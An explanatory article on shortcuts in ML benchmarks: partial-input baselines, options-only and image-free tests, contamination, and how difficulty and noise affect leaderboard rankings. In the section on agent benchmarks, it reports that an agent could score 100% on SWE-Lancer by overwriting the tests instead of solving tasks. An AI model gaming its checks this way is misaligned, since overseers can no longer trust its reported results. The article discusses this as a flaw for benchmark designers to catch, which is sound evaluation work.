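Gururangan and colleagues did not recommend simply deleting the easy examples. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word only in examples with the other two labels, making it a clue to those labels instead. Many easy examples also test real inference, such as recognizing that a dog is an animal.

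### What a partial-input baseline can prove

A partial-input baseline shows what a model could do with the clues, but a model that sees the whole input may not rely on them. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested this by taking examples that a hypothesis-only model had labelled correctly and editing the premise so that the right answer changed while the clue stayed in place. Models trained on both sentences could change their answers to match. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) tested more tasks and datasets, and found that some models trained on the full input do rely on such clues, depending on the task and data.

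A failed baseline also doesn't prove that a dataset is clean. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The two words revealed the label only in combination. A model that saw only one sentence could not detect the clue, but a model that saw both could get every answer right without understanding either.

### Why sentiment has no equally clean test

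A film review is a single text, so researchers cannot test for spurious features by hiding one of two inputs, as they can in tasks with paired texts. If they delete half of the review, the other half will usually still express an opinion, and a model that detects this opinion is doing what the task requires. Kaushik and colleagues tried to delete only the passages that carry the sentiment. This comes closer to isolating the spurious features, but someone has to decide which passages to delete, and some opinions may remain.

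Researchers can hide the order of the words instead. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find weaknesses in NLI data and models, groups word shuffling with partial-input baselines. "Not good, just bad" and "not bad, just good" contain the same words, so no model can reliably tell them apart after shuffling. If a model trained on shuffled reviews did almost as well as one trained on normal reviews, few of the labels would depend on word order.

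A bag-of-words model gives a rougher version of this test because it ignores word order. Naive Bayes with single words scored 81.8% on SST-2, so a model can label at least that share of the sentences correctly without word order. BERT-large scored 94.9%, with 72% fewer errors. But BERT has also learned from pretraining what rare words mean, which would help even if it ignored word order. Training BERT on shuffled text would separate the benefit of knowing more words from the benefit of using their order.

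Neither test identifies shortcuts the way hiding the premise does. "Superb" is still praise in a shuffled review, so a high score on shuffled text would show only that the benchmark rarely tests negation or sentence structure.

### Multiple-choice questions without the question

In many benchmarks for large language models, researchers can hide part of the input, such as the question in a multiple-choice test, which a model should need as well as the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models only the options from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter. LLaMA-2 had the highest score, 58.5% on the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a program wrote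 the wrong ones, so differences in style may have shown which answers were correct.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested twelve newer models by showing them the answer options without the questions, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 scored 55.7% this way on ARC, a set of school science questions. Reasoning step by step before answering improved the options-only score in 15 of 36 cases.

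A partial-input baseline measures how much one particular model can extract, so deleting the questions that this model answers correctly may leave others that a stronger model can answer the same way. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested this with 11,990 questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options of each question, eight times in random orders, and removed the questions that it got right at least five times. On the 8,128 that remained, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, also from the options alone.

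Ovcharov also corrected for models' tendency to favor certain answer options, which can look like a shortcut. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the remaining questions, apparently a little above chance, but it chose option A for 92% of them. A was correct for 29%, so this tendency alone would produce a score of 28.7%. After the same correction, GPT-5.6 still scored 26.5 points more than its tendency to favor certain options would explain.

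The problem does not affect every multiple-choice test. Ovcharov found only chance performance on LEXam, another legal benchmark. Its options are phrases such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question and mean nothing without it.

### Visual questions without the image

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on questions about images without supplying the images. The models often described the missing image in detail and then answered. Across six benchmarks, they on average kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy.

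That percentage overstates the problem, because it includes correct guesses. A model that guessed among five options would score 20% without the image. If it scored 40% with the image, it would appear to have kept half its accuracy, even though it had learned nothing from the text. For GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, a benchmark of questions about microscope images, the retained share is 71%. Subtracting 20 points for guessing from both scores reduces it to 57%. The effect is largest for yes-or-no questions, such as those in the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, where guessing is right half the time.

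The table compares scores with and without the required input. The figures for the judges' exam come from 400 of the questions left after filtering. The last column is the share of the model's errors on partial input that disappear when it is given the full input.

| Benchmark and model | Hidden part | Guessing, % | Without it, % | With it, % | Errors removed, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' exam, GPT-5.6 | Question | 25 | 52.4 | 95.8 | 91 |
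| Judges' exam, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Question | 25 | 34.3 | 74.0 | 60 |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | Image | 25 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 54 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | Image | 20 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 39 |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | Image | 20 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 31 |

GPT-5.6 scores highest without the required input, but its score also rises the most when the input is provided. On MicroVQA, giving GPT-5.1 the image removes less than a third of its errors, so its score of 61.5% is weak evidence that it can interpret microscope images.

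Asadi and colleagues also created cleaner versions of three benchmarks by removing every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left only about a quarter of the questions. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy with the image fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below chance. Much of this drop may come from the selection. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, so this method would remove about half of a benchmark that contained no clues. The same caution applies to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), in which at least one of five models correctly answered 46.1% of the questions without the image. In that study, seeing the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 points, depending on the subject area.

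### Training on the test set to find clues

Testing a model without the image shows what it can already answer, but not what it could learn from regularities in the benchmark. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that designers look for these regularities by training a text-only model on the test questions before release. They split the questions into five parts and test the model on each part after training it on the other four, so it never answers a question it was trained on.

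After this training, a small language model's score rose from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of rooms, and from 47.3 to 60.3 on CV-Bench, which asks about images. The clues were sometimes very simple. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions had the answer "2". Among CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects was closer, 64 mentioned books, and books were the right answer in 60 of them.

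Even simpler models can find such clues. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 43.0 on VSI-Bench, compared with 34.0 for a baseline that gave the most frequent answers. The forest used features such as the average size of each kind of object. Dishwashers, for example, barely vary in size, so a model can answer a question about how big one is without the video. The forest trains in seconds, and a designer can see which features it relies on.

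On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, the same training barely changed the small model's score. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relied mostly on knowledge from pretraining rather than on regularities in the test.

Ordinary training data can also raise a benchmark score if it shares the benchmark's regularities. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions produced with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 without them. The model could therefore have made nearly all of the improvement without the videos, though this does not prove that it did not use them when it had them.

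### Agents that pass by doing nothing

Agent benchmarks set tasks that require a series of actions, so the equivalent of a partial-input baseline is an agent that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested one on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. These tasks count as passed if the booking database stays the same, so the do-nothing agent passes all of them. Its 38% score on the airline tasks is higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

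By the formula, the GPT-4o agent scores (35 − 38) / 62 = −5%, meaning it made about 5% more errors than the do-nothing agent. It may still have been useful, because it may have completed many of the possible tasks and mishandled some of the impossible ones. A single success rate combines the two kinds of task, so the benchmark should report them separately.

Zhu and colleagues found a worse flaw in SWE-Lancer, a set of programming tasks. An agent could score 100% without solving any of them by overwriting the tests that checked its work. This inflation comes from the scoring procedure rather than from clues in the tasks. Developers can check a benchmark before publication with little effort by running one agent that does nothing and another that tries to cheat.

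### Inferring the missing question

A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may also be showing real ability. Suppose the options are "styrofoam plates", "motor oil", "medicine" and "soda can". The model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which would be a shortcut. It might also infer from the other three, which are hard to recycle, that the question is about recycling, and choose the can for that reason. That inference requires some knowledge of recycling.

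Balepur, Desai and Rudinger examined the reasoning that models wrote when they saw only the options. Sometimes the models used superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts, eliminated false statements or guessed the question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the answer was right and 9% of the time when it was wrong.

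The gap between 83% and 9% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that guesses the real question will usually get the right answer, and a model that has chosen a wrong option will tend to produce a question that fits it. Written reasoning also may not reflect how a model chose its answer, although these explanations passed several checks. Still, the 83% suggests that many of the successes involved more than a superficial cue.

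*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a later audit of twelve benchmarks, used this distinction to define a shortcut. It counted a question as having one only if language models answered it from the options alone and guessed the question incorrectly. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this definition reduced the share of questions with shortcuts from 83% to 6%. The 6% could be too low if models invent a plausible question after choosing an answer. It could also be too high, because a model that knows which options are true may not need to guess the question.

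Ten models were later given the full questions from all twelve benchmarks, and they averaged 77% both on those with shortcuts and on those without. The shortcuts that remained under this definition therefore did not noticeably raise scores overall.

If a model can answer correctly from the options alone, whether its score is inflated again depends on the ability the score is supposed to measure. One wrong option in the Ukrainian exam says that a child under 14 may carry out "various" everyday transactions, where the law says "minor" ones. A lawyer could reject that option without reading the question. The exam may therefore be a reasonable test of whether a model recognises correct statements of law, but a poor test of whether it can apply the law to a question.

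### Shortcuts and contamination

Scores can also be too high because a model saw the test examples during training, which is known as contamination. A model that has memorised the label of a particular IMDb review can get it right without a shortcut. A shortcut usually works on new reviews from the same source, but a memorised label does not, so a contaminated score is too high even as an estimate of accuracy on those new reviews.

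In the simplest cases, three changes to a test can separate the two.

| Change to the test | Effect on a shortcut | Effect on a memorised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Use new examples from the same source | Still works | No longer helps |
| Keep the examples but remove the cue | No longer works | May still help |
| Reword the examples but keep the cue | Still works | Helps less, or not at all |

Brown and colleagues' method is close to the first change. Their model gained 17.9 points on VSI-Bench questions it had not trained on, so the gain came from patterns shared between questions. Some questions were about the same room, so the model might have reused facts about it. But when Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about each room in the same part of the data, the gain was still 17.0 points.

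Partial-input tests alone cannot distinguish shortcuts from contamination, because a model that has memorised a question may identify it from the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger therefore gave models the question with four blank options, or with the correct answer in all four places. Only a model that had memorised the letter of the correct answer could do well, and the models almost never beat the baseline. This rules out simple memorisation of the letters, but a model might have memorised an answer's content without its position.

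To test whether the models had memorized the exam's wording, Ovcharov hid one of the wrong options and asked them to reproduce it, which they could not do from knowledge of the law alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they had probably seen some of the exam. But they were no more likely to answer those questions correctly from the options alone than they were the other questions. GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly ended before the exam was published, showed almost no ability to answer without the question. It is also a weaker model, however, so that result could reflect either its lower ability or its lack of exposure.

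Another method is to search for test questions online, as Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues did. They found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, ten models scored 85% on the questions that were online and 75% on the rest. Memorisation could explain the gap, but questions that appear on study websites may also be easier. The averages across the twelve benchmarks were 78% and 76%, and on several of them scores were lower for the questions found online.

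IMDb is especially exposed to contamination, because its reviews and test labels have been public since 2011 and developers rarely disclose everything in a language model's training data. A researcher could check for it by collecting reviews written after a model's training data ended and labelling them by the original star-rating rule. A model that had memorised the old reviews would do worse on the new ones, whereas one that relied on ratings in the text, such as "7/10", would do equally well on both.

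## When shortcuts change a ranking

Shortcuts change a leaderboard's order only if the models do well on different kinds of examples, as models A and B do in the illustration of difficulty weights. A correctly labels 97.5% of the easy reviews and 30% of the hard ones, while B correctly labels 87.5% and 60%.

To predict a model's accuracy on any mix of examples, multiply each group's share of the mix by the model's accuracy on that group and add up the results:

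expected accuracy = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₖaₖ

where s is a group's share and a is the model's accuracy on it. If a share h of the reviews is hard, this gives

A: 97.5(1 − h) + 30h = 97.5 − 67.5h

B: 87.5(1 − h) + 60h = 87.5 − 27.5h

A and B score the same when 10 = 40h, where h is the share of hard reviews, so B scores higher when more than 25% of the reviews are hard. A leads by 90.75% to 84.75% when 10% are hard, but B leads by 76.5% to 70.5% when 40% are.

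The same reasoning works for any pair of models in which one leads on the easy examples and the other on the hard ones:

break-even share = lead on easy / (lead on easy + rival's lead on hard)

A model that beats another on both the easy and the hard examples also beats it on any mix of the two. This held for the three inference models that Gururangan and colleagues tested on SNLI. DIIN beat ESIM and ESIM beat DAM on both groups, so the clues in the hypotheses probably raised all three scores without changing their order.

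Suppose one model always follows a cue, while another ignores it and labels 80% of reviews correctly whether the cue is right or wrong. The model that follows the cue scores 100% where the cue is right and 0% where it is wrong, so it leads by 20 points on the first group of reviews and trails by 80 on the second. The two models break even when the cue misleads in 20/(20 + 80) = 20% of reviews, and the model that follows the cue ranks higher below that share. But if both models follow the cue, both lose accuracy when it stops working, and neither overtakes the other. Whether shortcuts distort a real leaderboard therefore depends on how much the competing models differ in the shortcuts they use.

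### Rankings on new test sets

The best-known evidence that rankings are stable comes from image classification. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the steps that had produced the originals. They then retested a decade's worth of models. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, a straight line predicted the new scores well:

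new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

A model that scored 95% on the old test would score about 88% on the new one, and a model that scored 90% would score about 79%, so the better model's lead would grow from 5 points to about 9. On ImageNet, the fourth-place model moved up to first and the leader dropped to third, but both scored 72.2% on the new test, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points.

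Models probably scored lower on the new ImageNet test because its images were slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. They also considered whether years of competition had tuned the models to the particular images in the old test. That should have made later models gain less on the new test than on the old one, but those models gained more.

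This is good evidence that a score can be fragile while a ranking is not, but it is weak evidence about shortcuts. A new test set collected in the same way from the same source will contain the same spurious features, so a model that relies on them will do well on both the original and the new set. Test data from a different source are more informative because some of the cues may no longer work.

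Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) made many such comparisons in *Accuracy on the Line*, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's in-distribution accuracy against its out-of-distribution accuracy, on a scale that stretches out the values near 0% and 100%, and measured how closely the points followed a line using R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. R² was 0.991 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images drawn mostly from another collection, and 0.984 for satellite-image models tested on later pictures. Older methods such as logistic regression followed the same line as deep networks. If simple models had relied more on cues that failed in the new data, they should have fallen below it.

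There were exceptions. On microscope images of tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue, so reliance on those details could explain the spread, though Miller and colleagues did not establish the cause. In a wildlife task, the line relating benchmark accuracy to accuracy on photographs from new cameras was different for pretrained models and models trained from scratch, so two models with the same benchmark score could differ predictably on the new photographs.

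Models with similar scores can also change order even when R² is high. If scores range from 40% to 95%, the line can fit closely while the order among models between 93% and 95% is close to random.

### Transfer between SST-2 and IMDb

For sentiment, the most direct evidence is the transfer test by Hendrycks and colleagues. The table gives the accuracy of their ten models, with the training data named first in each column heading.

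| Model | SST-2 to SST-2, % | SST-2 to IMDb, % | IMDb to IMDb, % | IMDb to SST-2, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 95.6 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| BERT-large | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| BERT-base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 87.5 | 78.0 | 89.9 | 63.7 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 87.4 | 82.1 | 91.3 | 79.9 |
| CNN, word2vec | 85.3 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 83.0 |
| CNN, GloVe | 84.8 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 80.0 |
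| Averaged word2vec | 81.4 | 76.4 | 84.8 | 68.5 |
| Bag of words | 80.6 | 73.9 | 85.9 | 78.3 |
| Averaged GloVe | 80.3 | 74.5 | 83.5 | 77.5 |

The three transformers hold the top three places in the same order in every column. Of the 45 pairs among the ten models, only 4 switch order when the SST-2 models are tested on IMDb, and 6 switch in the other direction. A reader who used either leaderboard to pick the best model for the other kind of review would have chosen correctly.

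Lower in the ranking, the LSTM with word2vec vectors has a badly misleading position. After training on IMDb, it beats the bag-of-words model on IMDb by 4.0 points but trails it on SST-2 by 14.6, a gap too large to be sampling error. Critics of simple models would expect the LSTM to do better on SST-2 because it can use word order, which the bag-of-words model ignores. By the break-even formula, the bag-of-words model is the better choice once more than 4.0/(4.0 + 14.6), or about 22%, of the reviews are short snippets.

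The LSTM may have failed because it learned shortcuts specific to long reviews, or because it performs poorly on texts much shorter than those it was trained on. The same network with GloVe vectors scored 79.9% on SST-2, so the LSTM design alone does not explain the failure. A single unlucky training run might.

In a larger study, *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found mostly stable rankings among pretrained models. They fine-tuned models on GLUE's training data and tested them on 15 datasets from other sources. For SST-2, these were IMDb and reviews from Yelp, Amazon and the Indian retailer Flipkart. Across all eight tasks, the average GLUE scores of 19 models and their average scores on the new data have a rank correlation of about 0.95. ELECTRA-large came first on both. T5-small moved the most, rising from 17th to 12th.

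MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset, was an exception to the average pattern, as models with higher in-distribution scores tended to do worse on the new data. Yang and colleagues suggest that this can happen when the test set is small. All 19 models were pretrained transformers, so the study cannot show whether the ranking would hold between transformers and the simplest models.

### Models with different training data

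Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings, rather than scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks. One of his examples is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that its creators made as different from ImageNet as possible, except in size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

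In that experiment, every design learned from the same data. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) cites evidence that rankings are stable only under this condition. The naive Bayes, LSTM and BERT entries on a sentiment leaderboard only partly meet it, because they share the labelled reviews but BERT has also learned from much other text. Large language models do not meet it at all, because their developers choose different training data. The developers rarely disclose these data, and one model may have seen thousands of labelled film reviews and another very few.

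Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student has crammed and a better one has not. His remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same examples from the task before testing it. Guanhua Zhang, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tried this with 61 language models on 24 benchmarks, and the rankings agreed much better than before. Fine-tuning evens out preparation, but it could also teach every model the benchmark's shortcuts, so more consistent rankings do not prove that the top model understands negation best.

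Leaderboards based on votes can be fragile for a different reason. On LMArena, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* reports that changing under 1% of the data can put a different model on top if someone chooses which votes to change for that purpose. Random errors would affect the ranking much less. But the top of the SST-2 ranking is fragile too, since a tenth of a point there is only about two sentences.

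### Leaderboards that adjust for difficulty

If easy examples distort rankings, a leaderboard that accounts for difficulty should rank systems in a noticeably different order. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues tested this with item response theory in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (2021). They used 115 systems that had answered both the development and test sets of SQuAD 2.0, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages.

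Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order. On the test set, τ was 0.947 between the ranking by accuracy and the ranking by estimated ability, which adjusts for question difficulty. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in a different order is (1 − τ)/2. That is 2.7% here, or about 174 of the 6,555 pairs. Ranking by accuracy on the development set instead of the test set gave a τ of 0.953, which corresponds to about 154 pairs. Adjusting for difficulty changed the order about as much as using a different sample of questions.

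When Rodriguez and colleagues ranked systems on a small part of the development set, the adjusted ranking, which uses estimated ability, agreed better with the results on other questions than the accuracy ranking did. This advantage disappeared when they used all the questions. The τ between the development and test sets was then 0.950 for ability and 0.953 for accuracy.

The mathematics explains why so little changes. In the Rasch model, the best estimate of a model's ability θ is the value that makes the expected number of correct answers equal to the actual number:

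P₁(θ) + P₂(θ) + … + Pₙ(θ) = number correct

Every P rises with θ, so a model with more correct answers always gets a higher ability. If all the models answer the same examples, the Rasch ranking and the accuracy ranking are identical, however much the examples differ in difficulty. The version with a discrimination a for each example changes the equation to

a₁P₁(θ) + … + aₙPₙ(θ) = sum of a over the correct answers

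An example now counts in proportion to its discrimination, so a hard review with a = 0.5 counts half as much as an easy one with a = 1. Neither version gives extra weight for difficulty itself, so both measure something different from the scores of Mishra and Arunkumar.

Difficulty matters much more when models answer different examples. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) illustrates this with several simulations. In a simulation of GLUE, twelve models took all eight tasks, and both plain averages and item response theory recovered the true order perfectly. In a simulation of security products, by contrast, each product faced only some of the attacks, and the weakest product faced only easy ones. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.81 for plain averages and 1.00 for item response theory. Kang generated the data from the same equation that item response theory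 assumes, which favours that method. Plain averages are still a problem, because a model whose developers report only its IMDb score could look better than one that also has results on harder datasets.

Kang also cites a 2025 study by Luo and colleagues, in which rankings based on item response theory did better than accuracy rankings across six outside medical benchmarks. Comparing rankings with outside results is a stronger test than counting how many models changed places, because a new order may be worse than the old one.

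Even so, the usual form of item response theory is poorly suited to finding shortcuts. It gives each model a single ability, and a higher ability means a better chance of answering correctly on every example with a positive discrimination. That assumption fails if model A leads on easy reviews and model B leads on hard ones. Rodriguez and colleagues also tried a version with ten abilities per model, one of which might represent skill at exploiting artefacts in the data. This version predicted the models' answers well, but they had little success working out what each ability meant.

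### Objections to ranking on hard examples

One way to reduce the influence of shortcuts is to rank models only on hard examples. But if "hard" means the examples one model gets wrong, the test is unfair to that model and to models that make similar mistakes. Suppose three models tie at 90% on the full test, and a researcher keeps only the examples that the first gets wrong. The first now scores 0%. If the second shares half of the first model's mistakes, it scores 50%. If the third model's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it still scores about 90%.

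In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Jason Phang and colleagues found that when they filtered test sets with AFLite, the order of the models depended heavily on which model supplied the features for the filter. Samuel Bowman and George Dahl raised a related objection in 2021, that such a test may no longer cover skills the task requires if the filtering model already has them. On a sentiment benchmark, the filter might drop most of the plain praise, and a new model that failed on plain praise would then lose few points. Measuring difficulty with many different models, none of them in the ranking, reduces the unfairness but does not restore the missing examples.

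Small groups of examples also give noisy results. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n examples is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error is 0.5 points for a model that scores 95% on SST-2's 1,821 test sentences, and 3.6 points for a model that scores 60% on the hardest tenth (182 sentences). The true accuracy will usually lie within two standard errors of the score, which is about 94% to 96% on the full test and 53% to 67% on the hard part. If two models' errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference between their scores on the hard part is about 5 points, so even a 9-point lead could be chance.

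The same noise affects the break-even point. If A and B's results came from 80 easy reviews and 20 hard ones, as in the original illustration, B's 30-point lead on the hard reviews has a standard error of 15 points. If the lead were one standard error smaller, at 15 points, the break-even share would be 40%. If it were one standard error larger, at 45 points, the share would be 18%.

Hard groups also contain more than their share of wrong labels. If a share w of the labels in a two-class task is wrong, and models classify the mislabelled texts correctly as often as the others, every measured difference in accuracy between models is multiplied by 1 − 2w. If 29% of a hard group's labels were wrong, a 10-point lead would shrink to 4.2 points. The ranking would stay the same on average, but random variation could more easily hide it. The ranking could reverse if some models had learned to reproduce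 the labelling mistakes, as Northcutt and colleagues found with images.

The hardest examples also separate models poorly, as Varshney and colleagues found. Rodriguez and colleagues had found the same when they simulated a researcher who can afford to label only a few questions and wants to rank new systems. Picking the most difficult questions gave a worse ranking than picking at random, while picking those with the highest discrimination gave a better one. The reason is that an example's information about ability is

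a² × P(1 − P)

which is greatest when a model has a 50% chance of success. An example with P = 0.5 gives about five times as much information as one with P = 0.95, and an example with P = 0.05 is just as uninformative as the easy one.

This is also why hard examples are still useful. Nearly all SQuAD systems got the easy questions right, so the best systems differed from the rest mostly on difficult ones. For models that score above 95% on SST-2, the sentences they have a 50% chance of classifying correctly are ones a bag-of-words model would usually get wrong. The most useful level of difficulty therefore rises as models improve.

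### What a rank leaves out

Even a correct ranking may not tell users which model to choose. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) compares leaderboards with users' preferences. A gain in accuracy counts on a leaderboard only if it lifts a model past a rival, while any gain has some value to users. Users also value speed, small size, low energy use, fairness and reliability on unfamiliar text.

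Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of a task on which a simple word-sequence model scores 78%, an LSTM 81% and a BERT-based model 92%. A small, fast model with 85% accuracy might suit many users best, but it would never top the leaderboard, so researchers have little incentive to build it. They recommend that leaderboards also report measures such as model size and response time, and let users re-rank the models using their own weights.

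The SVM with naive Bayes weights makes about 88 mistakes per 1,000 IMDb film reviews, compared with 29 for the record holder. A company that wants a rough count of favourable reviews might accept the extra 59 mistakes for a model that runs on any laptop, but a company that answers every angry customer might not, even though the ranking is the same for both.

The expected mix of easy and hard examples is another preference of this kind. A leaderboard effectively uses the benchmark's mix, which may differ from the one a user will encounter.

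### Checks for readers

Readers can check much of this without training a model if the researchers publish enough detail. The SVM and LSTM that Kaushik and colleagues trained on 19,000 IMDb reviews are a useful test case because the SVM ranks higher on the original reviews, 87.8% to 86.3%.

1. **Put a simple baseline beside the scores.** Naive Bayes, trained on the same reviews, scored 84.3%. The SVM removes 22% of its errors and the LSTM 13%, so neither is far ahead of a model that only counts words.

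2. **Look at the results by group, and at how the researchers defined the groups.** On reviews that editors had changed to reverse the sentiment, the LSTM led by 68.0% to 60.9%. People made these edits without aiming at either model's mistakes, so the comparison does not have the unfairness of a filtered test. The edited reviews may still be unlike the hard reviews that people write naturally.

3. **Work out the error bars.** Each group has 488 reviews. The standard error of each score on the originals is about 1.5 points, as large as the SVM's whole lead. The LSTM's 7.1-point lead on the edited reviews is a little over twice its standard error of about 3 points, so it is probably real. These are cautious estimates for comparing two models on the same reviews. A count of the reviews that only one of them got right would allow a more precise test.

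4. **Estimate the mix for the intended use.** The break-even share is 1.5/(1.5 + 7.1), or about 17%. Suppose a user reads 200 of their own reviews and finds 30, or 15%, in which a few words overturn the impression given by the rest. The margin of error is about 5 points either way, so the true share could be on either side of 17%, and the user has no good reason to prefer either model on accuracy. BERT scored 93.2% on the originals and 88.3% on the edited reviews, so it beats both at any mix.
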